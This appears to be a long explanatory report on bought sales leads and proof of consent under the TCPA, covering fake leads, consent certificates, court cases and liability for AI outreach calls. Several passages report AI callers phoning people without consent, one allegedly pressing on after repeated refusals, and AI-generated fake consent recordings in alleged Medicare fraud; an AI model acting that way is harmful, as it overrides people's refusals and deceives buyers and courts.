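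2. On March 4, she tells the insurer to stop calling. The insurer adds her to its suppression list, the list of people it must not contact.
3. On April 10, the broker sells an aged copy of her lead to a second insurer, which knows nothing about her refusal.
4. The broker also sells a copy to the first insurer, with a new lead number and a purchase date of April 10.

If the first insurer's outreach agent checks the suppression list by lead number, it won't find her. If it assumes the newest record reflects her latest wish, it may find her refusal and override it. The insurer should match people by phone number and compare the date of the refusal with the date she filled in the form. A form from March 1 can't cancel a refusal from March 4, no matter when the insurer bought the copy, but a form she filled in herself in May might.

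Something like this may have happened in the opt-out experiment. Calls to all three groups increased after about 30 days. Vekaria and colleagues, who had also dealt with lead companies as buyers, think that sellers pass leads through several middlemen without reliably passing on the opt-outs. The timing fits the trade in aged leads, where the price drops after 30 days. But calls to the control group rose too, and unanswered calls don't show where the callers got the number. According to the researchers' slides, calls continued for more than a year.

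The second insurer has a harder problem, because its suppression list can't contain a refusal it never received. The researchers propose a central system that would send one opt-out to every company in the chain, and they want callers to check the Registry before each call. These measures would help with companies that obey the rules. But the central system would also need brokers to keep track of every buyer, which is a lot of work for a record that sells for 40 cents.

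The process in MediaAlpha's settlement is slower. Buyers of its healthcare leads must promise to delete a person's details within two weeks of MediaAlpha telling them that the person wants this. On moneygeek.com, the site with the most calls in the study, the calls were concentrated in the first week.

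## Checking a bought lead and its proof of consent

Before an outreach agent phones anyone on a bought list, the company can ask five questions about each lead:

1. Does the person exist?
2. Does the phone number belong to them?
3. Did they make the request?
4. When did they make it?
5. Which company and product was it for?

Software can compare names and numbers with other databases in seconds. The remaining questions are about a web page visit the buyer didn't see, so the buyer has to rely on another company's record of it.

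### Whether the person exists and owns the number

Made-up details are often easy to spot. The street may not exist, the number may be out of service, or dozens of leads may share one email address. Some records contain only the sample text from an empty form. In an example from Verisk's *TCPA Guardian (3rd Party) API* (2024), a technical guide to a lead-checking service, the software flags the name "JONNY BRAVO" and the email address "123@TEST.COM" as a form's default values.

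These checks catch careless bots and click-farm workers who type nonsense, but they miss invented people with convincing details. The made-up shoppers in the health-insurance study, for example, had real street addresses and working phone numbers.

A list can also include people who have died. In one Medicare case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the defendants bought the names of hundreds of thousands of patients from a marketing company, then billed for Covid-19 test kits that the patients, some of them dead, hadn't requested. Checking the list against death records would identify the dead patients, but it wouldn't show whether the living ones had requested a kit.

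A buyer can check whether a phone number belongs to the person named on the lead by comparing that name with the one a phone company or data broker holds for the number. A mismatch may mean that the name is made up, someone mistyped a digit, or the number now belongs to someone else. But the person's phone may simply be on a spouse's account, so this check rejects some genuine leads.

The FCC runs a database that shows whether a number has been permanently disconnected since a given date. It helps only if the buyer has the true date of the request. If a woman gave her number in March and lost it in April, a seller can make the number look safe to call by changing the date of her request to May.

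A lead with a real person's correct name and number passes all these checks, whoever supplied the details.

### Real people who never agreed

In 2017 the FCC invited public comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some online traffic. Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. These figures come from a report by New York attorney general Letitia James, cited in Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

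The campaign had hired six lead generators to attract people with gift cards and prizes and ask them to support the repeal. Nearly all of the generators "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the attorney general's report, as quoted by Common Dreams (2021).

ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake* reports that Fluent, the company behind the reward sites, allegedly got the names by copying the details of people who had registered with it in the past. When some of them complained, Fluent fabricated landing pages to suggest they had seen the request. Another contractor used names and addresses from a data breach dumped online in 2016. Other contractors passed the work to subcontractors, at least one of which didn't run any sign-up sites.

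The methods behind these comments would work equally well for sales leads. The people existed and their details were often correct, so many of the comments would have passed a check of names and addresses. One advertising company also "fabricated all or nearly all of the records of consent" in at least three other advocacy campaigns, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*.

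Reviewing the supplier's designs wouldn't have helped much either, because a mock-up of a form doesn't show that anyone filled it in. Wireless Estimator's *NY AG fines three companies $615K for faked net neutrality comments* reports that broadband groups had reviewed mock-ups of a banner advertisement that could supposedly collect people's details.

Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that Fluent and two other lead generators agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million. In 2023 three more companies agreed to pay $615,000. Two of them, LCX and Lead ID, had each fabricated responses for 1.5 million people, according to SHOOTonline. (Lead ID is not LeadiD, the consent certificate service.) Lead ID had also fabricated more than half a million responses for other campaigns, according to Insurance Journal's *3 Companies Fined for Millions of Fake Comments to FCC*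 (2023). Lead ID and its principal paid $30,000, less than two cents per fake response.

Fortune (2021) reported that the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", though the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Complaints are among the most useful warning signs for a lead buyer. If several people on a list say they never visited the site, the buyer should contact others on the list before accepting more paperwork from the seller, because Fluent allegedly responded to complaints by fabricating more paperwork.

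### What a consent certificate records

A consent certificate is harder to invent than a line in a spreadsheet because an outside company makes and stores the record. TrustedForm, which belongs to ActiveProspect, works as follows, according to Akhtar, in *TrustedForm Certify*, a help page for its customers:

1. The website's operator adds a TrustedForm script to the page with the form.
2. When someone opens the page, the script copies its text, images and layout, and starts logging clicks, scrolling and keystrokes.
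3. TrustedForm's servers return a unique web address for the record. The script puts this address in a hidden field of the form, so that it travels with the lead.
4. Recording stops when the visitor submits the form or leaves the page.

The finished certificate includes the page's address, the date and time, and the visitor's browser, operating system and IP address. A buyer can also replay the visit. According to Akhtar's *Certificates*, TrustedForm turns the email address and phone number from the form into coded "fingerprints" and compares them with those in the lead. This should catch a seller who attaches one visitor's certificate to another person's lead. The same help page warns buyers not to accept a picture or video of a certificate, since anyone could have altered it.

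Jornaya's LeadiD works in a similar way. Its checking service, TCPA Guardian, can flag that a seller may have changed a value after the visitor entered it. It also reports whether the visitor ticked the consent box, left a box that was already ticked, left it empty or unticked it. In one sample result from Verisk's guide, the certificate is authentic and the consent text matches the wording the buyer had approved, but the visitor did not agree to anything, and the result marks the consent red. A buyer that checks only whether each lead has a certificate would accept this lead.

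A certificate covers only part of what the visitor saw. The website's operator decides which pages carry the recording script and can delay the recording until, for example, the visitor clicks on a field. ActiveProspect permits this for technical reasons, such as forms that load in stages, but the recording may then miss an earlier page. It also won't include an email that promised the visitor a job interview.

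### Who was typing

Akhtar describes TrustedForm certificates as "indisputable evidence of consumer consent". Infutor's *TCPA Guardian*, the service's current sales page, promises a playback of "exactly what the consumer saw and agreed to". Both claims hold only if the person who filled out the form was the consumer.

Nothing in a certificate identifies the person who filled in the form. An IP address belongs to an internet connection, which a whole household or office may share. A matching phone fingerprint shows only that the form contained the number. Someone other than the number's owner may have entered it, or nobody may have typed it. In Jornaya's *Guardian TCPA Report*, a sample of what buyers receive, a match can also come from a value that was already in the form or in the page's web address. A website may fill in a returning customer's details for legitimate reasons, but a buyer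 should check the log to see whether anyone typed in the phone field.

The log can expose a crude bot, which might complete ten fields in half a second without moving the mouse. It is much less useful against a click farm, because real people do the typing. TCPA Guardian can warn that a third party entered the details, but only if the campaign was identified as a call centre, and a click farm is unlikely to disclose that.

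In *Hobbs v. Apollo*, a log showed that someone had entered Hobbs's details on August 29, 2018 at 3:57 p.m., from an IP address in Norcross, Georgia. Hobbs swore that he was driving from his job at the Atlanta Zoo to Columbus, Georgia, at that moment. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2020) reported that the court refused to enforce the website's arbitration clause against him. The log and Hobbs's testimony could both be accurate, because somebody else may have filled in the form.

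According to National Law Review's *CRUMBLING*, a company relying on bought leads has to establish that the form was valid, that it named the buyer, that the visit took place and that the consumer was the one who filled in the form. The article suggests that certificates might help with everything except the last point.

Asking for both kinds of certificate doesn't solve this, because both scripts would record the same stranger in the same browser. The two services are also less independent than they were. According to *TrustedForm vs Jornaya*, a blog post by the marketing company Elevarus, Verisk announced in January 2026 that it was selling the Jornaya business to ActiveProspect.

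A lead generator could check that a visitor has the phone whose number she entered by texting it a code and asking her to type the code into the form. This would stop most strangers from submitting someone else's number, but some genuine visitors would give up, and it wouldn't show that the visitor had read the consent text. A buyer can also email the person to ask whether she requested a call. The agent shouldn't treat silence as a yes, and a reply is weak evidence if whoever invented the lead controls the email address.

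### When the request was made, and for whom

A dishonest seller can give an old request a new date and charge the price of a fresh lead. Response Tree allegedly falsified where its leads came from, and a date in a spreadsheet is just as easy to change. A certificate makes this harder because the company that issues it records the time. ActiveProspect lets a buyer's software read the number of seconds since the visitor last did anything on the page. A "real-time" lead with a certificate age of five million seconds comes from a request made almost two months ago.

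Certificates also expire. TrustedForm usually keeps one for about 72 hours, or up to 90 days if it detects that the visitor submitted the form. Customers can pay to store it for longer, typically for up to five years. A company that buys a six-month-old lead may therefore get a link that no longer opens, and lose the easiest way to prove the request was genuine, even if it was.

Checking the date doesn't catch someone who types an old lead into a form again, because the new certificate correctly records the date of the visit, even though the person named in the lead didn't make it. A buyer may notice this by comparing each lead with those it bought before. If the same woman appears to have asked for a roofing quote from five websites in five months, she may have made all the requests herself, but it is more likely that somebody is reusing her details.

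The buyer also has to check that the person asked for calls from that buyer about its product. TrustedForm can search the recorded page for words the buyer requires or forbids, so a roofer could reject any lead whose page didn't contain its name. But a page that listed the roofer among 2,000 other names would still pass. TCPA Guardian also scores the consent text for font size and contrast, with the top size rating going to text of at least 16 pixels. The score would help catch tiny grey type, but it doesn't account for distracting pictures beside the text.

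In *Davis v. Clear Health* (2024), a lead vendor said that a man had visited a jobs site 11 times, and his lead ended up with a company selling health insurance, according to the National Law Review. He swore that he had never visited the site, and the court refused to send his case to arbitration. A quick look at the website would have revealed a problem. Even if he had made all 11 visits, a request for job listings is poor evidence that he wanted to hear about health insurance.

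### How many false leads get through

Suppose a company buys 1,000 leads, 200 of which are false. Its screen catches 80% of the false leads and wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine ones.

| | False | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Accepted | 40 | 760 | 800 |

One in 20 accepted leads is still false. If an agent phones each of those 40 people once in an artificial voice without valid consent, the company could owe $20,000 at the TCPA's basic rate of $500 per call, compared with $100,000 without the screen. The company also loses 40 people who wanted to hear from it, a fifth of the leads it rejected.

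The same screen gives very different results with different suppliers. If *p* is the share of false leads in the batch, their share of the accepted leads is 0.2*p* ÷ [0.2*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*)].

| False leads per 1,000 bought | False leads accepted | Genuine leads accepted | False share of accepted leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 40 | 760 | 5.0% |
| 400 | 80 | 570 | 12.3% |
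| 900 | 180 | 95 | 65.5% |

The row with 400 false leads matches the "up to 40%" claim by Rich Kahn, who sells fraud-detection software. Mondaq gives no method for the figure, and "up to" makes it a maximum rather than an average.

A buyer needs a separate estimate of the share of false leads from each supplier, because even a reliable market average wouldn't help it much. The New York investigation found companies that had made up nearly everything they delivered, while an honest website may sell very few false leads. The buyer can make this estimate by contacting a random sample of the people in a supplier's leads and asking whether they made the request.

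The 40 false leads that pass are also unlikely to be typical of the original 200. Here is one invented breakdown that fits the example:

| Type of false lead | Bought | Caught | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up person or dead number | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Real number with the wrong name | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Real person's details entered by someone else | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Old request with a new date | 20 | 8 | 12 |
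| **Total** | **200** | **160** | **40** |

The screen removes the numbers that nobody would have answered. Most of the remaining numbers belong to real people who never asked for the call, or who asked long ago. These people are the most likely to sue, but the buyer's sales team will notice fewer wasted calls and may conclude that fraud is no longer a problem.

A second screen that caught 80% of the remaining 40 would leave eight, but it could do that only if it checked something the first screen didn't. Another database of names and numbers would probably accept the same 24 entries whose details were correct, while a texted code might have stopped most of them.

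### Recordings of people who never spoke

Some companies collect consent by phone and keep a recording. These recordings became more valuable in Texas after the court in *Bradford* accepted spoken consent, but sellers can fake recordings too.

In June 2025 federal prosecutors in Chicago charged five people over an alleged Medicare fraud run through a call centre in Pakistan. The indictment, *United States of America v. Ruknuddin “Rick” Charolia* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), alleges that the organisation obtained patients' Medicare numbers by hacking websites, copying data from public ones and falsely advertising free health products. The organisation allegedly sold laboratories the numbers along with fabricated records and recordings, some made with AI, in which patients seemed to agree to receive Covid-19 test kits.

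Providers submitted about $703 million in allegedly fraudulent claims, and Medicare and private Medicare plans paid about $418 million, according to CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025). The government seized about $44.7 million. These totals don't show how much money the AI recordings brought in, because they also cover genetic tests and equipment such as braces, and the indictment mentions the recordings only in connection with the test kits.

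Charolia, the lead defendant, is still wanted and may be in Pakistan, according to *Ruknuddin “Rick” Charolia*, a notice from the health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG). The Jerusalem Post named three of the other defendants as fugitives too. The charges remain allegations.

In a similar case in June 2026, prosecutors in the same district charged Amirali Bhimani, of Naperville, Illinois, with selling patients' information to laboratories and helping to supply fake recordings of the patients' consent. The person who provided the recordings allegedly told him they were AI-generated. The laboratories billed Medicare about $342 million for test kits and received about $240 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, in *United States Attorney Andrew S. Boutros Announces Charges Against Two Chicago-Area Defendants* (2026).

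Fake recordings can be made without AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Case Summaries* describes another test-kit case, in Louisiana, in which the defendant and others allegedly paid for "clearly fabricated recordings" of people posing as patients. Medicare paid about $11 million on the claims in that case. AI could make such recordings cheaper and more varied, so a buyer who listens for the same actor on every call may no longer detect the fakes.

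A buyer could instead ask for evidence that the call took place. Someone can generate an audio file without phoning anyone, but a real call should appear in a phone company's records with the right number, time and length. The buyer also has to check that the number belongs to the patient, because the seller may have dialled an accomplice. For a sample of recordings, the buyer can contact the people named, using details from another source, and ask whether they remember agreeing.

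### Using the proof in court

An accurate certificate may still be useless in a lawsuit if the company handles it badly. Toby Hoy sued Medicare Health Advisors over calls that she said were prerecorded and made without her consent. The company had bought leads from another business and hired a call centre, Virtual Buddy 24/7, to phone people and transfer them to its staff. Medicare Health Advisors said that human callers had phoned Hoy with her consent, and asked a federal court in Iowa to rule in its favour without a trial.

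On August 7, 2026, the court refused. The company had submitted the lead record and a Jornaya report from Verisk, but no witness with personal knowledge had confirmed that they were authentic. The court treated them as hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof that their contents are true. The records came from three companies and were "layered one atop another", according to the National Law Review.

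The court noted that an exception for business records, Rule 803(6), might apply, and it didn't find that the records were false or that certificates are never admissible. To use the exception, the company needed a witness who knew how the records were made and could explain this to the court. It hadn't provided one or argued that the exception applied. A lead buyer should therefore find out, before a dispute, who at the lead generator and the certificate company could testify, because a small generator may have closed by the time somebody sues.

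Medicare Health Advisors' recordings were also incomplete. They began when the call centre transferred Hoy, so they couldn't show whether she had heard a recorded voice before that. A company that buys transferred calls needs a recording of the whole call, including the part before the transfer.

Even if a judge admits a certificate, the plaintiff can deny having made the visit it records. In a case about the loan website LowerMyBills, the lead came with a Jornaya record, but the plaintiff swore that she had never visited the site. Her statement was enough for the court to refuse to enforce arbitration, according to TCPAWorld's *QUESTION OF FACT* (2024). Someone, often a jury, has to decide whom to believe in such a dispute, because the denial doesn't prove that the record is false.

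CarShield, which sells vehicle service contracts, tried to end a lawsuit at the start with a web-form record. The plaintiff, Morris, swore he had never visited its website and said the IP address on the form pointed to CarShield itself. In March 2026 a federal court in Missouri let the lawsuit continue. The court said CarShield could have gotten the details of Morris's car from someone else, so having them didn't prove consent. TCPAWorld's *SERIOUS STUFF* (2026) reported that the judge also warned both sides about the penalties for false evidence.

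A court accepted less proof in a 2025 case that Kelley Drye describes. The lead vendor's website required visitors to enter their details and agree to its terms before anyone contacted them, and the court treated this process as circumstantial evidence that the plaintiff had consented. Because he might have agreed to the calls, the court found that he wasn't typical of the people he wanted to represent in a class action.

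### When the person suing filled in the form

People who deny filling in a form are sometimes lying. Daniel Human sued Fisher Investments under the TCPA in 2024 over calls he said he hadn't asked for. Fisher responded with a fraud claim, alleging that Human, or someone acting for him, had submitted an online form to create grounds for the lawsuit.

According to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025), the court said in September 2025 that the texts on Human's phone fitted Fisher's theory that he gave companies his real number with a false name so that their calls would look unsolicited. The phone had received texts addressed to at least a dozen names, but hardly any to him. An expert who had analysed thousands of phones said he had never seen one like it. Human had also disposed of a computer hours before a forensic expert was due to examine it, and had filed more than 65 TCPA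 lawsuits in one year.

In March 2026 the court found that Human had deliberately thrown the computer away. On September 30 it found that he had intentionally filled in the form and brought the lawsuit in "complete bad faith". Human, his lawyer and the lawyer's firm must pay all of Fisher's defence fees, according to Legal 500's *COMPLETE BAD FAITH* (2026). Fisher had until October 22 to submit its bill.

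Human had tried to drop the case by January 2025, but Fisher kept going through appeals and a bankruptcy filing, according to TCPAWorld's *INHUMAN* (2026). TCPAWorld, which writes from the defence side, acknowledges that most companies find it far cheaper to settle. A simple check of the name against the number might have kept Fisher from calling. The mismatch would have looked like fraud by the lead generator, but whatever the cause, it would have been a good reason not to call.

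Other companies have made similar accusations. In a Florida case, GMHC alleged that a woman named Smith had lied during a recorded call about her age, her interest in health insurance and her wish to hear from the company again. The judge ruled only that the allegations were detailed enough for GMHC's fraud claim to proceed, according to Duane Morris' *“Calling” Out Fraud* (2026). American Home Shield accused another plaintiff of requesting its texts through a web form and said he had taken his laptop to an IT professional shortly before he sued, according to an opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin.

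These cases don't show how often people set up lawsuits, and TCPAWorld points out that some people who deny filling in a form have forgotten doing so. An outreach agent can't tell during a call whether the person has forgotten, is lying or is the victim of a false lead. If somebody says, "I never asked for this," the agent should stop calling, and the company should keep the certificate, the lead and the full recording, because they may help to show who is right.

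## Who is liable when the consent is false

Consent is a defence that the caller has to prove, so the caller bears the risk if nobody can establish who filled in a lead form. Other companies may also be liable, including businesses that handled the lead before the call and any company the caller was working for.

### A consent nobody could trace

In August 2019 Joseph Mantha, whose number was on the Do Not Call Registry, received eight texts in ten days offering car insurance quotes. QuoteWizard, which had bought his details, said he had asked for quotes on a website called Snappy Auto. In *Mantha v. QuoteWizard.com, LLC*, Judge Sorokin (2022) traced the lead to Fenix Media, a company in Bosnia that said it ran the website. Fenix sold the lead to Plural, which sold it to RevPoint, which sold it to QuoteWizard. Each seller promised by contract that the lead complied with the TCPA.

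Testimony in the lawsuit contradicted the record of Mantha's supposed visit to the website. The visit was linked to two IP addresses, one belonging to a customer in New Jersey and the other to a customer in Massachusetts. The New Jersey customer and the Massachusetts customer's niece, who had access to his connection, denied under oath any link to Mantha or the website. A witness from Jornaya testified that the LeadiD number attached to the lead had no connection with Mantha or Snappy Auto. QuoteWizard said Plural had attached the wrong number by mistake.

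QuoteWizard pointed out that Mantha had not preserved his browser history. Sorokin replied that even if Mantha had visited the site, that wouldn't prove he had consented. QuoteWizard could say only that "someone, somewhere" had entered his details. The court ruled for Mantha on consent without a trial.

A company with good records can win just as quickly. In February 2026 a federal court in Texas ruled for a debt collector without a trial because its clear records outweighed the plaintiff's uncertain memory, according to Faegre Drinker's *TCPA Case Tossed Because Defendant's Unequivocal Records Trumped Plaintiff's Equivocal Recollection* (2026). In May a court in Tennessee refused to delay a ruling for a woman who suspected lead fraud. Kelley Drye reported that she hadn't explained her theory of the fraud, although the company, Hume Health, had stated under oath how it got her number.

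### Relying on a vendor's promise

QuoteWizard also argued that it had relied on its suppliers in good faith. Sorokin rejected this because the TCPA imposes strict liability, so a company that contacts someone without consent is liable whatever it believed. Its beliefs matter mainly when a court decides whether to triple the damages. He added that contractual guarantees alone would be weak proof of good faith anyway, particularly as RevPoint had no independent way to check its data.

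QuoteWizard's best precedent was *Sandoe*, in which another judge of the same court accepted a company's reasonable reliance on consent as a defense. But unlike QuoteWizard, that company had started with valid consent, given by the number's previous owner before the number was reassigned. Several federal appeals courts don't excuse a company even for relying on a previous owner's consent.

### When another company makes the call

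A company that phones leads with its own outreach agent will usually be liable directly for unlawful calls, since the software is only its means of calling. If a seller hires another business to make the calls, courts turn to agency law, where an "agent" is a person or company acting for someone else. The seller can then be liable in three ways:

- It controlled the caller or authorised the calls, which lawyers call actual authority.
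- It did something that led the person called to believe, reasonably, that the caller was acting for it. This is apparent authority.
- It accepted the benefit of the calls afterwards, while knowing the facts or ignoring warning signs. This is ratification.

All three came up in a lawsuit against Royal Seas Cruises, which had hired a company called Prospects DM to find potential customers by phone. Prospects played recorded voices, asked people about products ranging from medical equipment to holidays, and transferred likely buyers to Royal Seas. The plaintiffs, John McCurley and Dan Deforest, said they had never agreed to the calls.

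Royal Seas won in the trial court, largely because of its contracts. According to TCPAWorld's *Miraculous TCPA Win* (2021), the judge asked whether the contracts authorised illegal calls, rather than just calls in general. That test favours sellers, because contracts hardly ever tell a call centre to break the law. The appeals court didn't review this point because the plaintiffs hadn't argued actual authority in time.

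In *McCurley v. Royal Seas Cruises, Inc.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that a seller must personally ensure consent for every call made on its behalf. The court also found no apparent authority, because there was no evidence that Prospects, the company making the calls, had mentioned Royal Seas before transferring anyone. The result might differ for an outreach agent that names the seller at the start of each call, using a script the seller approved.

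Royal Seas had a weaker defense against ratification. It knew that Prospects used recorded voices and had transferred 2.1 million calls to it in 18 months. In 2017, 80,081 of the transfers supposedly came from people who had consented on a single website, diabeteshealth.info, a number the plaintiffs' expert found implausible. Among 560 customers who bought something, 13% had phone numbers that didn't match Prospects' consent data, and for 31%, the number and surname didn't both match. McCurley's number came with the name "Jose Fernandez".

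The Ninth Circuit held that these facts could support a finding that Royal Seas should have investigated, and sent the ratification question back to the trial court. It didn't find Royal Seas liable, and the decision isn't binding precedent. Still, Royal Seas already had data that contained the warning signs. TCPAWorld's *20MM Marketing Calls to Sell 560 Cruise Tickets* (2022) calculated that Prospects had made 35,710 calls for each sale.

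A seller with no such warning signs has a better defence. In *Black v. SunPath*, Robin Black argued that SunPath had ratified a telemarketer's call by accepting the resulting sale. A federal judge in Tennessee disagreed, because accepting the sale didn't show that SunPath knew how the telemarketer had obtained it. Manatt's *Contract Terms Protect Seller From Marketer's TCPA Violations* also credits the contract, which prohibited TCPA violations.

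A vendor's promise therefore protects a seller that outsources its calls more than one whose own AI agent dials. This gives sellers a reason to outsource and avoid looking closely at the results. *McCurley* limits that strategy, because a seller can be liable if it keeps taking customers from a caller while ignoring evidence that the consent is false. A seller whose software automatically compares names with numbers will also find it harder to claim later that it had no warning.

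Complaints can give a company the same knowledge. In *Durham v. Clarity Debt Resolution*, Durham alleged that Clarity was on the calls and provided an agreement from another company, Aspire. He alleged that Aspire then received a request to stop, but 60 more calls followed. On October 2, 2026, a federal court in Tennessee found that, "as alleged, Aspire ratified" the calls, according to Mondaq. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so Durham still has to prove his allegations.

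The defendants in *Durham* also claimed that he had consented by answering the call and talking to Clarity's representative. The court said this "gets things backwards", because a conversation can't provide consent for the call that started it. An outreach agent that asks "Is it all right if I tell you about our offers?" has the same problem, because the company needed consent before it made the call.

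### From the seller to the model developer

Most lawsuits over AI callers first target the business that wanted the customers. Mortgage One Funding, a Michigan lender, has faced a proposed class action since February 24, 2026. The complaint alleges that people who had not given written consent received calls about refinancing in an artificial or recorded voice. It accuses Mortgage One of making the calls itself or through telemarketers, so the plaintiffs can pursue the lender either way. Mortgage One had not responded in court when Inman published *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls*.

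Three law firms face a similar lawsuit over an AI agent that looked for clients with injury claims. The plaintiff says the agent kept trying to sell her legal services even though she answered "no" several times. She is suing under the TCPA and three Texas laws, and National Law Review described the case as pending. One Texas claim is that the firms hadn't registered as telephone sellers, and proof of consent might not defeat that claim. Another relies on a ban on lawyers seeking clients by phone.

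*Baus v. Allstate* seeks to hold an insurer liable for AI calls allegedly made by a lead vendor. Steve Baus, who lives in Washington state, says he began getting AI calls about insurance in November 2022. The caller used the name "Consumer Insurance Association", allegedly a trade name of the lead vendor InboundCD, and said it worked with insurers "like Allstate, State Farm, and Farmers". Glenn, from the Hardin Agency, which bought leads from InboundCD, then phoned to apologise for missing the transferred call. Baus told him the AI call was illegal. A few days later, InboundCD's AI allegedly called again and tried to transfer Baus to Allstate.

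Baus is suing all three companies. Troutman Amin's *NOT AGAIN* reported the lawsuit before any court had ruled on it. His strongest claim appears to be against InboundCD, which allegedly placed the calls. His conversation with Glenn could help show that Hardin knew about the AI calls before the second one. Allstate is harder to hold liable, because a caller can mention an insurer without its permission, and apparent authority must come from Allstate's own conduct.

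A recent California case shows that profiting from a message doesn't necessarily make a company liable for it. A woman who received texts promoting Direct Auto Insurance sued the company behind that brand, but in June 2026 the court dismissed her claims because she had offered too little to connect the company to the sender. She then sued S. Brown & Associates, which administered the temporary insurance on her new car. The texts mentioned that insurance and its expiry date, details that only S. Brown and the car dealership had, according to National Law Review's *CAUGHT BETWEEN DEALER AND CUSTOMER*. The court let this claim proceed. If an AI outreach agent personalises messages from a customer database, the details it includes could link the messages to its operator in the same way.

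The broadest claim so far names OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Twilio, which provides phone services to other businesses. A Virginia man named Lowrey got a voicemail from "Emma" about his late father's estate, then a call from "Nadine" with the same pitch. When he tried to stop the calls, the voice allegedly read out an OpenAI error message saying it had exceeded its "current quota".

National Law Review's *OPENAI LIABLE FOR ROBOCALLS/TEXTS* (2025) reported that the plaintiff suing OpenAI wants to represent everyone in the country whose number was on the Do Not Call Registry and who received marketing generated on an OpenAI platform without consenting to it. According to the article, the case might have merit if OpenAI knew, or should have known, that customers were using its products to break the law, but it would probably face "massive hurdles".

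On October 1, 2026, the court in Virginia ruled that texts aren't "telephone calls" under the part of the TCPA that lets people sue over Registry violations, and that mobile phones aren't residential lines. These holdings, described in National Law Review's *COMING OUT SWINGING*, weaken Lowrey's Registry claims but don't settle whether a model developer is responsible for its customers' calls.

Agency law is little help to Lowrey against OpenAI. A company can ratify an act only if the person who did it was acting, or claimed to be acting, on its behalf. Fresh Start Group, the company allegedly behind the messages, was looking for its own customers, not OpenAI's. Even if OpenAI knew about the calls, that wouldn't make Fresh Start its representative. Lowrey would probably have to show that OpenAI itself made the calls, which is difficult if it only supplied the model and someone else chose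 the numbers.

A platform that sells an outreach agent as a complete service is more exposed to liability, because it looks much more like the caller if it picks the leads, supplies the consent records and dials the numbers. Lead vendors and platforms can also break the TSR by knowingly helping a telemarketer that violates it, and the FTC doesn't have to show that the telemarketer was working for them.

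### What 40 false leads could cost

In the earlier screening example, 40 false leads got through for every 1,000 bought. If an outreach agent phones each of those people five times in an artificial voice without valid consent, it makes 200 unlawful calls. The damages are $100,000 at the basic $500 per call, or $300,000 if a court triples the full amount. Each repeat call adds to the damages, so a setting that makes the agent retry unanswered numbers can be expensive.

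Suppose instead that all 40 people answer the first call and object, but the agent calls each of them four more times. A court might award $500 for each of the 40 first calls and $1,500 for each of the 160 later ones, for a total of $260,000.

Britney Gaitan, a Las Vegas estate agent, faces a claim of this kind. She used an online service to collect the details of homeowners whose property listings had expired or been withdrawn, then uploaded the list to software that left recorded voicemails on two days. She had no record of consent. In March 2026 a federal court allowed a class action against her, according to Duane Morris' *Nevada Federal Court Certifies A $3 Million Dollar TCPA Class Action*.

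The *Mantha* case also became a class action. QuoteWizard had bought about 5.1 million of the phone numbers in its texting records, according to the court order in FindLaw's *Mantha v. QuoteWizard.com, LLC*. An expert narrowed these to the numbers of people on the Registry who had received at least two texts and met other criteria. Many or all of them may have completed a form. But the forms didn't name QuoteWizard, so the court could consider that defect for everyone at once, as TCPAWorld's *LEAD GEN MELTDOWN* (2024) explained.

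| | Phone numbers | Calls or texts | At $500 each | At $1,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 false leads | 40 | 200 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Gaitan | 983 | 1,983 | $991,500 | $2,974,500 |
| QuoteWizard | 66,693 | 314,828 | $157,414,000 | $472,242,000 |

Companies that settle usually pay much less than these sums. QuoteWizard agreed to pay $19 million, or about $60 per text, without admitting liability. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved the settlement in *Mantha v. QuoteWizard.com, LLC* (2025) and awarded the lawyers $6.3 million of it in fees. In August 2026 a court approved a $1.93 million settlement by Molina Healthcare over calls to wrong numbers using an artificial or prerecorded voice. That came to about $103 for each of 18,794 people, according to Troutman Amin's *AVOIDABLE*.

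The outcome in *Mantha* might be different in some courts today. In 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, reached the same conclusion about texts as the Virginia court in Lowrey's case, while the Ninth Circuit held the opposite. These rulings on texts don't help a company whose agent calls people using an artificial voice.

### When the vendor can't pay

A lead buyer's contract may include an indemnity, the vendor's promise to cover the buyer's losses if the consent is false. The person who received the calls can still sue the buyer, which then has to recover the money from the vendor. A vendor that sold 1,000 leads at $5 each took in only $5,000, compared with the $100,000 in the example. If the vendor has $15,000 left when the claim arrives, the buyer must pay the other $85,000, plus its own legal costs.

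Some lead vendors have little money for a buyer to recover. The government suspended Response Tree's entire $7 million penalty because of the company's finances. In *Mantha*, the promises went back to a business in Bosnia, and a buyer trying to enforce one there could spend more than it recovered.

A buyer can reduce its risk by holding back part of the price until it has contacted a sample of the leads, or by requiring insurance that specifically covers TCPA claims. Holding money back for a month or two offers limited protection, because people have four years to sue under the TCPA and a small vendor could easily close in that time. Baus's lawsuit, for example, concerns calls from 2022.

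### Lawsuits that plaintiffs set up

Defence lawyers complain that some people encourage illegal calls in order to sue over them, and the court's finding of bad faith against Daniel Human supports their complaint. The law makes this tempting, because a plaintiff can collect $500 per call without proving any financial loss, and a company may settle even a weak claim to avoid the cost of fighting it. In *Mantha et al. v. QuoteWizard.com, LLC*, the plaintiff's lawyers said in a filing that they had issued 30 subpoenas and taken or defended 23 depositions.

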